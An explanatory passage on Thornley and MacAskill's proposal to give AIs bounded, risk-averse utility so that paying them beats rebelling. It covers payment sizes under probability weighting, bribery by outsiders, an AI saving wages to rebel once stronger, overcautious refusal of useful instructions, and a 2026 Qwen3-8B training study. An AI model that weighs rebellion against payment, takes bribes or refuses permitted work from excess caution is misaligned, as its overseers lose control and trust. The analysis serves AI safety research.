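Thornley and MacAskill's target does not overweight small probabilities, but an AI might keep such a tendency from its earlier training. The figures below extend their example to that case and are not from their paper. If q is the chance of successful rebellion and p is the chance of being paid, the necessary payment is

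x = −(1/α) × ln(1 − w(q)/w(p))

Without weighting, w(q) and w(p) equal q and p. Throughout the table, α is fixed at 0.01 and p at 51%. The last column uses the 1992 weighting function with γ = 0.61.

| Chance of successful rebellion | Payment without weighting | Payment with the 1992 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $393 | $442 |
| 1% | $2 | $14 |
| One in a million | 0.02 cents | 5 cents |

In the 1% case, the weights are 5.5% for rebellion and 42.6% for payment. Their ratio is 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the probabilities, and the payment rises about sevenfold. The one-in-a-million figures are only illustrative, since Tversky and Kahneman did not trust their function at such low probabilities.

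All the payments remain small because the AI's utility is bounded. Overweighting a 1% chance multiplies its importance by 5.5, but the prize can never be worth more than 1 unit of utility. As long as the AI gives more weight to likelier events, a 51% chance of payment gets more weight than any smaller chance of success, so some finite payment is always enough.

With linear utility, the payment grows in proportion to the prize. The developer would have to offer about 2% of the prize without weighting and 13% with the 1992 weights, or about $20 billion and $130 billion for a prize of $1 trillion. Training an AI to have bounded utility could therefore limit the damage from a taste for long shots without removing the taste.

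### Caution, delay and bribes

This function limits the utility of gains, but utility falls without limit as wealth becomes negative, so the AI is extremely averse to gambles like L when the rare loss is large enough. At α = 0.01, an AI that starts with nothing would refuse a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000, whatever it stood to gain otherwise. The loss has a utility of about −485 million, so even at those odds it outweighs any possible gain, which is worth at most 1.

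An AI like this might refuse useful instructions because they slightly increase the risk of a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI could also use its payment to make a catastrophe less severe. If it thinks it has at least a 50% chance of receiving and spending its payment in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that double the risk. It will tolerate a tenfold increase if it puts that chance at 90%, but a thousandfold increase would require 99.9%. Forethought concedes that this leaves part of the problem unsolved, and advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints.

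In ordinary work, an employer could make the AI less cautious with its user's money through incentives, for example by paying it a fixed bonus with a probability proportional to the profit it makes. The AI's expected utility would then rise in proportion to expected profit, so it would act as if it were risk-neutral about the profit. This would fail if the AI also weighted probabilities, because the value it places on a chance of the bonus would no longer rise in proportion to that chance.

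An AI could also cooperate for now, save its wages and rebel when it is stronger. Forethought replies that the wages are small, that the AI would be reluctant to grow its savings through risky investments and that it would always have future wages to lose. Greater wealth also wouldn't make it more willing to take risks. But the scheme can fail if the AI becomes more powerful. If its chance of success rises to 60% while its confidence in payment stays at 51%, no payment is enough, since even an unlimited one has an expected utility of only 0.51. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit for extremely powerful AIs, and hope that earlier AIs will help make those safe.

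Outsiders could also try to hire the AI, but Thornley and MacAskill expect it to trust its developer more, because an outsider's offer might be a test and the outsider might not pay. If the AI thinks its developer is 51% likely to pay a promised $394 and the outsider is 50% likely to pay, it will choose the developer's offer even if the outsider promises the whole universe.

That reply works for promises but not for cash in advance. A sure $72 has a utility of 0.513, so the AI would prefer it to any promise, however large, that it thinks its developer has a 51% chance of keeping. If the AI were 95% confident that the developer would keep its promise, the outsider would need to offer about $300. Bounded utility lets the developer pay the AI little, but it also lets outsiders bribe it cheaply, unless accepting the money puts the AI's future wages at risk. Larger promises from the developer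 would not help much, so the defence depends on monitoring and on the developer's reputation for keeping promises.

### From small prizes to enormous ones

One training method that Forethought suggests is to offer an AI real lotteries, such as a choice between a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10, reward it for choosing the option the target function ranks higher, and let it spend what it wins. The prizes must be large enough to distinguish the target attitude from risk neutrality. At α = 0.01, the $10 gamble is worth $4.88 under the target function, so an agent with the target attitude would take it, just as a risk-neutral agent would. A choice between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100 is more informative, because the gamble is worth $38 under the target function and only the risk-neutral agent would take it.

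Another method adds payments to ordinary training and sets them so that the AI's expected utility rises in line with its expected score. If scores run from 0 to 1, a payment of −100 × ln(1 − 0.9 × score) dollars does this. A perfect score earns $230 and a score of one half earns $60. The method would not work if the developer scored only the best of eight attempts, because the training would then favour something other than a high average score.

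Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so its caution has to carry over from small gambles. In August 2026, Thornley and other researchers reported training models on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then testing them on choices between a modest payment and a less likely prize far larger than the world economy. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the modest payment about 2% of the time. That share rose to 70% after supervised fine-tuning, 52% after DPO and 39% with a steering vector.

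Supervised fine-tuning thus did better than DPO, whereas Wang and colleagues generally found the reverse when the test gambles resembled the training ones. A method that closely matches a target within the training range may not work best beyond it. The caution also partly carried over to choices about lives saved, computing time and a user's money. But even the best models took the enormous long shot about a third of the time, which is far too often for this caution to serve as a safeguard.

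These choices also don't show what the models learned. When one prize is astronomically large, an agent with bounded utility picks whichever option is more likely to pay, and so does an agent that compares only the probabilities. Multiplying every prize in R and L by ten could distinguish the two agents. At α = 0.01, R would then be worth $280 and L $223 under the target function, so an agent that had learned that function would choose R. An agent that picks the option with the better chance of its higher prize would choose L.
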